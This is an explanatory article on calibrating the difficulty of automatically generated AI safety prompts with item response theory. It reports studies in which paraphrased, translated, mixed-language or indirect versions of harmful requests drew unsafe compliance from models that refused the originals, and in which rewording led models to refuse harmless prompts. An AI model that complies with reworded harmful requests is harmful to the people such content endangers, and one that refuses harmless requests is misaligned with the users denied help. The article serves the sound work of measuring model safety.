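# Calibrating the difficulty of automatically generated AI safety prompts with item response models

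## What it means to put a safety prompt on a difficulty scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is, and place both on one numerical scale. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to safety tests for language models, in which a tester sends a model a set of harmful requests and counts the refusals. Programs now write many of those requests. A common method starts from one original request, called the seed, and applies a rule, called a perturbation, such as paraphrase, translation or a change of register. Each resulting prompt is called a variant. If testers knew the difficulty of every variant, they could use new prompts each time and still compare the results.

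### Why refusal rates do not compare

Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 generated prompts and another refuses 75 of a different 100. The first model may be more cautious, or it may have had easier prompts, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

Testers already work under these conditions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which one language model invents test scenarios and another plays them out with the model under test. Two runs from the same configuration file produce different scenarios. The overall rate of the behaviour under study mostly varied little across three repeats, so some of the random variation between scenarios averages out. But this holds only while the generator stays the same, since swapping the model that conducts the conversation shifted the scores substantially. Gupta and colleagues advise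 citing every score with its configuration, and offer fixed single-turn prompts to anyone who needs exact comparability.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates, the shares of harmful requests that a tester gets a model to fulfil, are comparable. In their opening example, two attack methods score 0.65 and 0.40 on the same model. Those scores are indisputable as a record of the test. Using them as evidence that one method is better in general means treating each as an estimate of a success probability over a wider population of requests, which the test prompts represent. The comparison then needs conceptual coherence, meaning that the two probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures its own probability accurately. The authors draw a parallel with drug trials, where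 nobody would compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another, however many patients took part.

Safety tests fail these conditions in ordinary ways. With no attack applied, different models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 supposedly harmful prompts in one published set. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of the provider's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. They also show how scoring can mislead, using a constructed case in which two models each comply exactly half the time and an automatic judge scores about 80% of each model's responses correctly. Because the judge overcounts compliance for one model and undercounts it for the other, the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%.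 The counting rule also matters, because a request that succeeds once in a hundred tries on average has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises this diagnosis for not quantifying the missing evidence. Item response theory can quantify one part of the problem, the differences between prompts.

### The response matrix and the two formulas

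The data form a table, the response matrix, with a row for each language model and a column for each prompt. A cell holds 1 if the model's response is scored as safe and 0 otherwise. The models are the test-takers, and each prompt, together with its scoring rule, is an item. For a harmful prompt, 1 normally means that the model refused. Some tests also include harmless prompts that look dangerous, for which 1 means that the model answered. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) code responses to both kinds of prompt this way in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

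The difficulty of a safety prompt is how hard it is to respond to it safely. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a higher value means that even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely. A blunt request for something obviously terrible is therefore an easy item because nearly every model refuses it, while a harmful prompt that even cautious models answer is a difficult one.

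Georg Rasch published the simplest version of item response theory in 1960. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out the general framework in a 1968 book, to which Allan Birnbaum contributed the two-parameter version. Lalor, Wu and Yu believed their 2016 paper, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, was the first to apply the theory to language processing. Applications to safety benchmarks followed in 2026.

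Rasch's formula gives each model a position θ (theta), here the safety trait, and each prompt a difficulty b. The chance of a safe response depends only on the distance between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When θ equals b, the chance of refusal is one half. A model at θ = 1 refuses prompts with b = −1 about 88% of the time and prompts with b = 2 about 27% of the time. Those rates alone would suggest two very different models, but a tester who knew the prompts' difficulties would estimate a θ near 1 from either set. In *Item Response Theory*, a review of the statistics, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) name this as an advantage over older test theory, which relies on the total score and struggles when people answer different questions. To estimate the difficulties, the tester needs either some models that have answered both sets of prompts or some anchor items, which are prompts that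 appear in both sets and are assumed to be equally difficult in each.

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance rises with θ:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a prompt with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a model at θ = 1.5 has a distance θ − b of 1, and multiplying by a gives 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, P is 1/1.22, or about 82%. For a model at θ = −0.5, the distance is −1, exp(1.5) is about 4.48, and P is 1/5.48, or about 18%. Rasch's formula in effect fixes a at 1, so under it the same two models would refuse 73% and 27% of the time. Calibration works in reverse, estimating a and b for every prompt from the ones and zeros in the matrix.

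The extra parameter makes prompts harder to rank because it allows their curves to cross. Under Rasch's formula the curves never cross, so the harder prompt is harder for every model. For example, a second prompt with a = 0.5 and b = 0 has a lower difficulty in the 2PL than the prompt above, yet a model at θ = 2 refuses the prompt above 90% of the time and the second only 73%. Models below θ = 0.75 refuse the second prompt more often. Difficulty in the 2PL is only the value of θ at which a model refuses half the time, so very cautious models may still answer a prompt with low difficulty if its discrimination is also low. Most work on safety prompts uses the 2PL anyway, because discriminations differ too much to ignore. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark they examined.

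Neither formula can repair a bad item. A harmless question about dating apps in a set labelled harmful would get a very high difficulty because even the most cautious models answer it, and from difficulty alone it would look like an unusually good test of safety. Low discrimination can help identify such items, but somebody still has to read the prompts. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found that many items with low discrimination in capability tests were mislabelled.

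### How much one prompt can tell

A prompt is useful for measuring a model only if its response could plausibly go either way. Item information puts a number on this. For the 2PL it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

and it is greatest where θ equals b, where it comes to a²/4. For the prompt with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 the values run as follows.

| Safety trait θ | Chance of refusal P | Information |
|---|---|---|
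| −0.5 | 18% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.34 |
| 3.5 | 99% | 0.02 |

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a model's estimated θ is roughly one over the square root of the total. Very safe models are hard to measure precisely with ordinary prompts because each prompt gives little information about them. Twenty prompts like this one would place a model at θ = 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, but a model at θ = 3.5 would need about 460 of them for the same precision.

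If every model refuses a prompt, P is close to 1 for all of them, so the prompt gives almost no information for telling them apart. Its difficulty can't be estimated reliably either. A value of −5 fits a column of ones well, but −10 fits better, so the estimate falls towards minus infinity unless the analyst constrains it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drop such items before fitting. These items contribute nothing to the scale, but a tester may still have reason to keep a few, because it would be important to know if a new model failed one.

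The factor P(1 − P) is also the variance of a single yes-or-no response, so the most informative prompts are the ones whose outcome is least predictable on any one try. Gupta and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios that nearly always or hardly ever produced the behaviour had steady scores, while scores for those in the middle varied from run to run. Mid-range scenarios also varied more when they were reworded. Some of the apparent effect of rewording a mid-range prompt may therefore be ordinary run-to-run noise.

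### Origin, unit and what "stable" means

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, so every probability stays the same. Doubling every θ and every b while halving every a also leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) gives the algebra. Because these versions fit any data equally well, analysts fix one by convention, usually by giving the test-takers in the calibration an average θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As Lalor and colleagues explain, a score of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of that population.

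Difficulty values can therefore change even when the prompts stay the same. Suppose three prompts have difficulties of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and a tester recalibrates with a newer group of models whose average on the old scale is 1 and whose standard deviation is 2. The difficulties become −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. All three are lower and the gaps between them have halved, but their order is the same and the middle prompt is still midway between the others. Anthropic addresses this problem in an index of general capability that it fits in a similar way. In the system card (the report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it anchors the index by setting an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, at 130. Anthropic refits the whole index with each update, and the values of earlier models shift by less than the reported error.

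A stable scale is one on which differences in difficulty keep their order and relative spacing when the models, the prompts or the date change. A tester can check this by plotting the old difficulties of a set of prompts against the new ones. If the points fall close to a rising straight line, only the scale's origin and unit have changed. If they bend or scatter widely, the prompts have shifted relative to one another, and no conversion from the old scale to the new one will work. Under the theory, the points should fall on a straight line if its assumptions hold for both groups of models, and whether they hold depends on the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say in a companion post, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, that new settings and future models will need their own calibration.

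### The assumptions behind the scale

Unidimensionality is the assumption that one trait accounts for the systematic differences in how models respond. A test might have ten prompts about fraud and ten about dangerous medical advice. One model refuses all the fraud prompts and two of the medical ones, and another does the reverse, so each refuses 12 of 20. If the prompts are otherwise alike, the two models get the same θ, although they respond differently to 16 of the 20 prompts and no single ordering of the prompts by difficulty is right for both. Statisticians can instead estimate several traits for each model, but this produces several scales. Whether refusal needs more than one trait is an empirical question.

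Local independence is the assumption that, once θ is known, the response to one item doesn't help predict the response to another. Responses to any two prompts will still tend to be correlated across all models, because cautious models refuse most prompts and lax models refuse few. The assumption applies only among models with the same θ. Suppose half of these models refuse a certain prompt and half refuse a close paraphrase of it. If the responses are independent, a quarter of the models will refuse both. If the paraphrase is in effect the same question, the figure will be nearer to half. Treating such prompts as independent makes θ look more precisely estimated than it is. Twenty independent prompts of the kind in the table give a standard error of 0.3, but twenty paraphrases that always get the same response provide only as much information as one, and the true standard error is about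 1.3.

Differential item functioning, or DIF, means that an item is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group with the same θ. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reading test with a passage on a subject that one group knows better. For safety prompts, suppose one developer happened to train its models on a published prompt. At θ = 0.5, other models refuse that prompt half the time, while this developer's models refuse it 82% of the time, as if its difficulty had dropped from 0.5 to −0.5. On all other prompts, this developer's models are no more cautious than the others. A difference in average caution between two developers is not DIF. Telling the two apart requires some items that work the same way for both groups, because if every prompt were easier by the same amount for one developer's models, the data would look the same as if those models were safer.

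Machine-generated prompts are more likely to violate these assumptions than ordinary exam questions are. Fifty variants of one seed prompt are similar by design, and responses to a translated prompt may depend on a model's command of the language as well as its caution. Developers also keep releasing new models after the prompts are calibrated. The question is whether a generated prompt's difficulty is still stable enough for a tester to estimate it once, or predict it in advance, and then use it to compare models tested on entirely different prompts.

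## Generating variants of a prompt and measuring how much they change refusal

Exam boards ran short of questions long before safety testers did. An exam that people can sit at any time of year needs a large bank of questions, because candidates remember them and pass them on. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite estimates that one hand-written question costs $1,500 to $2,500 and that a 40-question adaptive exam with two sittings a year needs a bank of at least 2,000, for a total of $3 million to $5 million. Programs can write questions far more cheaply, but testers also need to know how difficult each new question is, and trying out thousands of them on real candidates is often not feasible. Automatic item generation tries to avoid these trials by controlling what changes between variants of a question, so that they share a difficulty the testers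 already know.

### Item models, radicals and incidentals

The basic tool is the item model, a template with fixed text and slots to fill. Here is a harmless one for a language model:

*My [object] lock is jammed and it belongs to [me / my neighbour]. How do I open it?*

With five objects (bicycle, shed, suitcase, locker, garden gate) and two owners, the template yields 10 prompts. Adding a slot with four opening phrases makes 40, and producing each prompt in six languages makes 240. The maximum is the product of the number of values in each slot, so a few slots can yield many prompts. Gierl and Lai turned one surgical exam question about a hernia into a template with seven slots, such as the patient's age and the site of the lump. Their program skipped combinations that make no medical sense and still produced 256 questions. A second version, which also varied the wording of the sentences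 around the slots, produced 16,384.

In the lock template, the owner is probably a radical, a feature that changes an item's difficulty, because a cautious model may be more likely to refuse when the lock belongs to somebody else. The object is probably an incidental, a feature that doesn't affect difficulty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) credits both terms to a 2002 book by Irvine and Kyllonen. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) gives a clearer example, a test in which people memorise a list of numbers. The length of the numbers is a radical, since three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones. The particular digits are incidentals, as long as the list excludes memorable numbers such as 222.

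Isomorphs, or clones, are items that share their radicals and differ only in incidentals. Testers intend them to be interchangeable. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, use "variant" only for an item whose radicals have changed, whereas in safety testing a variant can be any prompt derived from a seed.

A question writer has to decide which features of a question affect its difficulty and which don't. In the approach called strong theory, the writer starts from a tested account of how people solve the question and uses it to predict which features should matter. In weak theory, the writer relies on experience, usually taking an existing question and changing the parts that look unimportant. Safety testers who reword prompts are using weak theory, because they pick changes that seem to preserve the meaning and find out afterwards whether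 refusal changed.

Even in educational testing, changing the incidentals sometimes changes an item's difficulty. In *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003) used 20 item models to generate three test forms of questions from the quantitative part of the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Each form had its own version of every question, and each of 277 people was randomly assigned one form. The difficulties of the versions correlated between 0.80 and 0.88 across forms. Some of the shortfall from 1 is sampling error, because only about 90 people took each form. This is a good result for weak theory, but the versions are still some way from interchangeable.

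Jahn and colleagues studied a test in which people memorise which of 20 emblems goes with which frame. The radical is how alike the shapes look, and the incidentals are the random pairing and order of the emblems and the choice of wrong answers. Among 208 people, average scores were 11.1, 9.4 and 7.4 from the easiest level to the hardest. The earlier study that collected these data compared two random arrangements at the middle level and found a gap of 1.11 points, almost two-thirds of the roughly 1.7-point difference between the easiest and middle levels. Jahn and colleagues nevertheless found that incidentals had little effect overall. A second sample of 204 people, each with their own arrangements, had similar averages.

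Rewording a published prompt may also do little to hide it from a developer who has trained a model on the original. People who retake a test usually do better, and Sommer and Arendasy report that the gain is often almost as large when the new questions differ only on the surface as when they are identical to the old ones. The same may be true of language models.

### No answer key carries over

An exam template can fix the correct answer for every question generated from it. In one template from Bejar and colleagues, a map has a scale such as 1 centimetre to 30 kilometres, and the candidate compares the distance between two cities on the map with a second length. The program calculates the map distance and rounds it down to the nearest ten centimetres to get the second length. If the cities are 2,000 kilometres apart, the map distance is just under 67 centimetres and the second length is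 60 centimetres. The first quantity is greater whatever numbers are used, so the correct answer is always A.

In the lock template, changing the owner changes what counts as a safe response as well as how hard it is to give one. The right response is to help if the lock is mine, but it is debatable if the lock is my neighbour's, since the neighbour may have asked me to open it or may be away on holiday. A tester therefore has to settle the scoring rule for each version before interpreting its difficulty.

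Most variants of safety prompts are made by perturbing a finished request, not by filling a template's slots from lists of permitted values. SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, included linguistic mutations of its requests in 2024. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) applies seven kinds of change to 97 of the original SORRY-Bench requests. Its program swaps in synonyms, inserts or deletes an adjective or adverb, switches between first and third person, paraphrases the whole request, or replaces one social group with another. It can also combine these changes. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) introduces the ParaGuard dataset, which has five generated paraphrases for each of 2,000 harmless requests. The paraphrases change the vocabulary or register, make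 keywords softer or harsher, or rewrite the request freely.

A free paraphrase can change a dozen features of a prompt at once, so if refusal also changes, we can't tell which feature was responsible. Gierl and Lai give the same warning about their second template, which varies the sentences as well as the slots. This makes the questions look less alike, but it also makes their difficulty hard to predict, and Gierl and Lai expect that testers may have to try out such questions in the usual way.

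If the language model rewriting the prompts was trained to refuse harmful requests, it may also refuse to rephrase them, or may soften them. If this happens mostly with the worst requests, the remaining variants will be milder than the seeds. Some earlier studies asked the model under test to do the rewriting as part of the prompt, so their results can't separate its skill at rewriting from its tendency to refuse.

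### Checking that the request survived

Moshood and colleagues' results show why somebody has to read the variants. Their program threw out candidates that were ungrammatical, unnatural, too far from the seed in meaning or nearly identical to it. To make the final set, a variant also had to differ enough in wording from its seed and its siblings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a minimum difference of 0.2 kept 11,081 variants covering all 97 seeds, while a minimum of 0.6 kept 205 covering 48. They chose 0.4 and had 1,836 variants after one more filter.

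They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which refused 94 and 93 of the 97 seed requests. Three automatic classifiers voted on every response and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the seed but complied with a variant. Three researchers read all 312. In 159 of them, the variant no longer carried the seed's harmful intent, and in another 65 the researchers were unsure or couldn't agree. The variant was sound in the remaining 88 cases, but the model had really complied in only 19 of them. The failure rate, out of all pairings of a model with a variant whose seed it had refused, was about 9% according to the classifiers and about 0.6% according to the researchers.

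A separate check of 150 variants was more reassuring, finding that 134 kept the original intent. The two findings are compatible because models tend to answer the variants that have lost their harmful intent. Suppose 10 variants in every 100 have become harmless, and a model answers all 10 of them plus one of the 90 that are still harmful. Ten of its 11 apparent failures then come from harmless prompts. Checking a random sample therefore reveals little about the variants that would look most difficult. A calibration would give the broken variants very high difficulties, for the same reason as the dating-app question in a set of supposedly harmful prompts.

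In the human check, the three researchers agreed only moderately on the flagged cases. They read only the cases the classifiers had flagged, so they may have missed genuine failures among the others.

Automatic similarity scores are a weak substitute for reading the variants. ParaGuard uses a small sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings, and accepts a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.60 or more. Moshood and colleagues used a small encoder from the same family and required 0.85 in the final set for every kind of change except swapping social groups, but about one variant in ten in their sample had still lost its intent. The choice of encoder also matters. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, screened machine-written personality questions with five different encoders and assembled 40-question forms from the questions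 that remained. Forms built with different encoders typically had only 6 questions in common. Brooks wasn't working with safety prompts, but a tester who filters variants this way should expect the choice of encoder to strongly affect which ones end up in the item family.

### One request in five forms

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, designed their experiment around these problems. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence, and prepared each in five forms:

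- the original English request
- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating it into a distant language and back
- a Chinese translation
- a mixed version, with an English sentence frame and Chinese noun phrases
- an indirect or hypothetical question

The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect question, and software that never refuses produced all the other new forms. Every variant was ready before the test began, and all five tested models received identical text. The models ran at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in word choice.

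A different company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each of the 9,250 responses on whether it was a refusal and whether it contained practically useful harmful content, which Zhou and colleagues call unsafe compliance. A person also labeled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement on unsafe compliance was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It was 0.92 for English responses and just over 0.8 for Chinese and mixed-language ones, so the judge seems to have worked reasonably well across languages.

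The table gives the percentage of the 370 requests that led to unsafe compliance. Its last two columns combine the forms.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese translation | Mixed language | Indirect question | Unsafe in at least one form | Safe in the original, unsafe in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
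| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 | 6.2 |

Averaged over the models, the rates differ little between forms, from 7.9% for the indirect question to 12.5% for the Chinese translation, with the original at 12.4%. Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four new forms with the original on each model, for a total of 20 comparisons. They tested whether, among the requests whose outcome changed, significantly more changed in one direction than in the other. After correction for the number of tests, 6 of the 20 differences were significant, and in 5 of those the new form made the model safer. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests became unsafe and 2 became safe. The other 14 results don't prove that wording had no effect,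 since a typical comparison had only 26 changed outcomes and could detect only a lopsided split.

The perturbations change the results for individual requests, even though a tester looking only at these averages might conclude that all four are incidentals, apart from the odd exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 55 requests in their original form and on no more than that in any other form, yet it failed on 103 requests in at least one of the five forms. The other 48 were safe as originally written, so a benchmark that used only the original wording would have missed these failures. Across the five models, such new failures make up 5% to 13% of all 370 requests, or 6% to 15% of those that were safe in their original form.

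Four extra attempts also give a model four extra chances to fail, even if the wording makes no difference. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues sent the original form of each request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. DeepSeek-V3's responses were worded differently in 98% of the repeats, but the verdicts never changed, and neither model produced a new failure on the 370 requests. This is strong evidence that ordinary randomness doesn't explain the effect in those two models. The check didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest effect in the table.

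Errors by the judge are harder to rule out. If it wrongly marked 1% of safe responses as unsafe in each of the four new forms, and the errors fell on different requests, nearly 4% of requests would look like new failures. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, repeating the original form can't detect errors that appear only with the other forms. Their second judge, GPT-4o, disagreed with the first on about 5% of 250 responses. Some of the new failures are therefore quite likely to be spurious, particularly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the smallest figure, 5.4%. The 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be much harder to explain by judge error.

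Lost intent seems to matter less in Zhou and colleagues' study than in Moshood and colleagues'. The judge rated 92% to 94% of the paraphrased, translated and mixed versions as keeping the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions, so indirect questions appear safer partly because some became milder requests. Leaving out all the variants that failed this check lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined rate only from 27.8% to 25.9% and didn't change the rate for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. The contrast is probably due partly to the scoring rule. Zhou and colleagues' judge counted only useful help with the *original* harmful request, so a helpful answer to a softened question wouldn't normally count, whereas Moshood and colleagues' classifiers recorded only whether the model complied with what it was asked. The newer models in Moshood and colleagues' study also refused nearly everything,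 so there were few real failures and the false ones made up a larger share. Still, Zhou and colleagues used the same judge to check intent and to score safety, and having people read the new failures would be more convincing than either.

### Harmless requests change too

A model that sometimes fails when a harmful request is reworded might have a specific weakness in its safety training, or its behaviour might be unsteady around sensitive topics in general. Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. Between 6% and 18% of these prompts were answered in the original wording but refused in some other form. The rate was 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3, well above their rates of new failures on harmful requests (5.4% and 6.2%). The two sets of requests cover different topics, so these rates aren't strictly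 comparable. But rewording can add refusals as well as remove them, which general unsteadiness explains better than a one-way loss of caution does.

Anonto and colleagues tested ParaGuard's harmless paraphrases on a larger set of models. The share of prompts refused ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62% for Llama 2 13B, with Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refusing about 4.7%. They then compared every refused prompt with the most similar prompts that the same model had answered, using a score based on how the model processes the words of each. For Mistral 7B, 41% of the refusals scored above their threshold for serious inconsistency, compared with only 0.4% for Qwen 3 8B. They take this to mean that two models can refuse equally often but differ greatly in consistency.

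That reading is open to question, because the score rises when the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours look more different to the model, which could equally be a reason to treat them differently. The score also doesn't count the families in which a model answered some paraphrases and refused others, and a tester would need that count to know whether siblings share a difficulty. Zhou and colleagues report a similar measure for harmful requests. The share that a model refused in some forms but not in others was 15% to 18% for the two GPT models, 24% for DeepSeek-V3, 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

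### The same intent at different difficulties

A perturbation is an incidental only if the variant is as difficult as its seed. A perturbation that made every prompt harder by the same amount would be almost as convenient, because a tester could measure the shift once and add it to every seed's difficulty. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the perturbations neither left difficulty unchanged nor raised it by a constant amount.

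We can roughly estimate how translation into Chinese changes difficulty by treating all 370 requests as equally difficult and applying Rasch's formula, in which a difference in difficulty is a difference in the logarithm of the odds of a safe response. For GPT-4o-mini, the odds fall from about 12 to 1 in English to 6.4 to 1 in Chinese, so the translated prompts are harder by about 0.6. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds rise from 5.7 to 1 to 11.8 to 1, so the translated prompts are easier by about 0.7. No single correction for translation would suit both models. The two shifts average close to zero, so a tester who saw only the average would classify translation as an incidental, a feature that doesn't affect difficulty.

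The scoring rule can also determine whether translation appears to make prompts more or less difficult. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe compliance fell by 7 percentage points, but its refusal rate also fell, from 71.4% to 58.6%. Responses that neither refused nor gave useful harmful content rose from about 14% to about 34%. If 1 in the response matrix means "refused", translation made the prompts more difficult for this model, but if 1 means "not harmful", it made them less difficult. Part of the gap may come from the experiment's limit of 256 tokens per response, or roughly 200 English words, because some responses may have been cut off before they reached anything harmful.

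Perturbations also affect some requests more than others. GPT-4o's failure rate stayed between 4.3% and 7.0% in every form, so no perturbation changed it much on average, but about 26 requests that were safe in their original form failed in at least one other. These flips don't measure how far a request's difficulty moved. At temperature 0, whether a model refuses a given prompt is nearly fixed, so a request it only just refuses can flip after a tiny change, while one it refuses firmly may become much harder without any visible effect. Counts of flips from five models show that siblings are not interchangeable, but not whether the typical gap between them is 0.1 or 1 on the difficulty scale. Estimating that gap requires responses from many more models and a statistical treatment of the spread within families.

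People mostly don't use models at temperature 0, and at ordinary settings the same prompt can get different responses. Moshood and colleagues took every variant that the classifiers had flagged and ran it four more times, with Claude Opus 4.8 on its default settings and GPT-5.5 on its default reasoning level. The models complied again in about 80% of the reruns. Some drop was inevitable, because these prompts were included only because the models had complied the first time. Even so, a tester who sends the original once and five variants once each can't tell an effect of wording from chance. Sending the original as many times as there are variants would give a fair comparison, and it requires only the extra responses.

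This applies to the lock template as well as to harmful requests. A shed and a suitcase may well be interchangeable in it, but adding "medicine cabinet" to the list of objects could make a cautious model hesitate even when the owner is "me". The object would then be a radical for that model but still an incidental for a laxer one. This change wouldn't be visible in the template, so its author would have to run every object with both owners on a range of models, several times each. Any finding that the object is an incidental would apply only to the objects tested and to models like the ones in the trial.

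## Estimating difficulty from the responses of language models

To find the difficulty of every prompt in the lock template, a tester has to send all the prompts to many models and estimate their difficulty from the responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did the largest calibration of this kind for safety prompts, running 192 models on eight existing benchmarks with 5,255 items. The steps would be the same for a set of generated variants.

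### From responses to ones and zeros

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent each prompt to each model once, at temperature 0, and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. They then judged each response with the method its benchmark prescribes. AdvBench uses a program that searches for set phrases, HarmBench uses a language model, and Do-Not-Answer uses a trained classifier.

Some judges give grades, which the tester has to reduce to 0 or 1. Spagliardi and colleagues, who calibrated six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each, recorded a 1 only for the highest safety category. A slightly careless answer therefore scores 0, just as detailed harmful instructions do, and a more lenient cut-off would have given the prompts lower difficulties.

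The next step is to drop the items on which all models agree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped only 188 items, either for this reason or for missing responses, since one lax model among 192 is enough to keep a prompt in. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) calibrated 20,986 items from other kinds of benchmark on 114 models. They dropped 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety questions.

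### Fitting the curves

If we knew every model's θ, we could estimate a prompt's difficulty by plotting refusals against θ and fitting a logistic curve. Estimating θ would be just as easy if we knew the difficulties. When we know neither, joint estimation alternates between updating the items with the θ values fixed and updating the θ values with the items fixed, until the estimates stop changing. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, reject this method because each new model adds another unknown θ, so the item estimates can stay biased however many models the tester adds.

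Marginal maximum likelihood, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, avoids the problem by not estimating individual θ values during the fit. It assumes that θ follows a bell curve φ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and averages over it. For a model m with responses x₁, x₂, … to items with curves P₁, P₂, …, the likelihood is

L_m = ∫ ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xⱼ (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1−xⱼ) φ(θ) dθ

and the fit looks for the values of a and b that make the product of L_m over all models as large as possible. The usual algorithm starts from provisional item values and works out how plausible each point on a grid of θ values is for each model. It then treats these plausibilities as fractional counts of models at each grid point, refits every item's curve to them, and repeats. At the end, each model receives the θ that is most probable given its responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately,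 since a single trait doesn't account for all eight.

Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference. It starts with a prior for every unknown, which is a distribution over the values considered plausible before seeing the data. It then adjusts a set of simple distributions until they approximate what the prior and the data together imply. The method is fast, and their whole analysis took one or two hours on ordinary processors.

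The choice among standard fitting algorithms seems to matter little for prediction. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted the same formula in four standard ways to 12 models' answers on capability tests, and all four predicted unseen answers with 71% to 72% accuracy. A neural network of their own design reached 80%. They also report that the item estimates stay similar when they refit on random subsets of the items. But they used the same 12 models each time, so this doesn't show whether 12 different models would give the same difficulties.

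### Checks that a fit can hardly fail

After fitting the curves, Spagliardi and colleagues compared the predicted share of models that respond safely to each item with the observed share. The typical error was between 0.008 and 0.038, depending on the benchmark. As they point out, this tests the fit on the same data that produced it. The test is also lenient, because the fit can adjust each item's difficulty to match the observed share.

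They also found that ranking models by θ gives almost the same order as ranking them by raw safety score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. The formula almost guarantees this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, set out the reason. At the best-fitting θ,

Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) = 0

so for a given set of items θ depends on the responses only through Σ aⱼxⱼ, which is a raw score with each item weighted by its discrimination. With hundreds of items, the weighted and unweighted scores will usually rank models in nearly the same order. The agreement shows that the fit ran properly, and it would probably be just as high if refusal involved two or three separate traits.

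Hiding some of the responses and predicting them from the rest is a harder test. Land and Bikel did this and found that their fitted model predicted the hidden responses well, with the worst errors in subsets with many mislabelled items.

### Items with no finite estimate

Suppose six models have θ values of −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. The lower three comply with a prompt and the higher three refuse it. If the difficulty is 0, the 2PL gives this pattern a probability of 0.16 when the discrimination is 1, 0.40 when it is 2, 0.84 when it is 5 and 0.99 when it is 10. A steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the discrimination has no upper limit. The responses don't determine the difficulty either, because any value between −0.5 and 0.5 fits equally well once the curve is steep enough.

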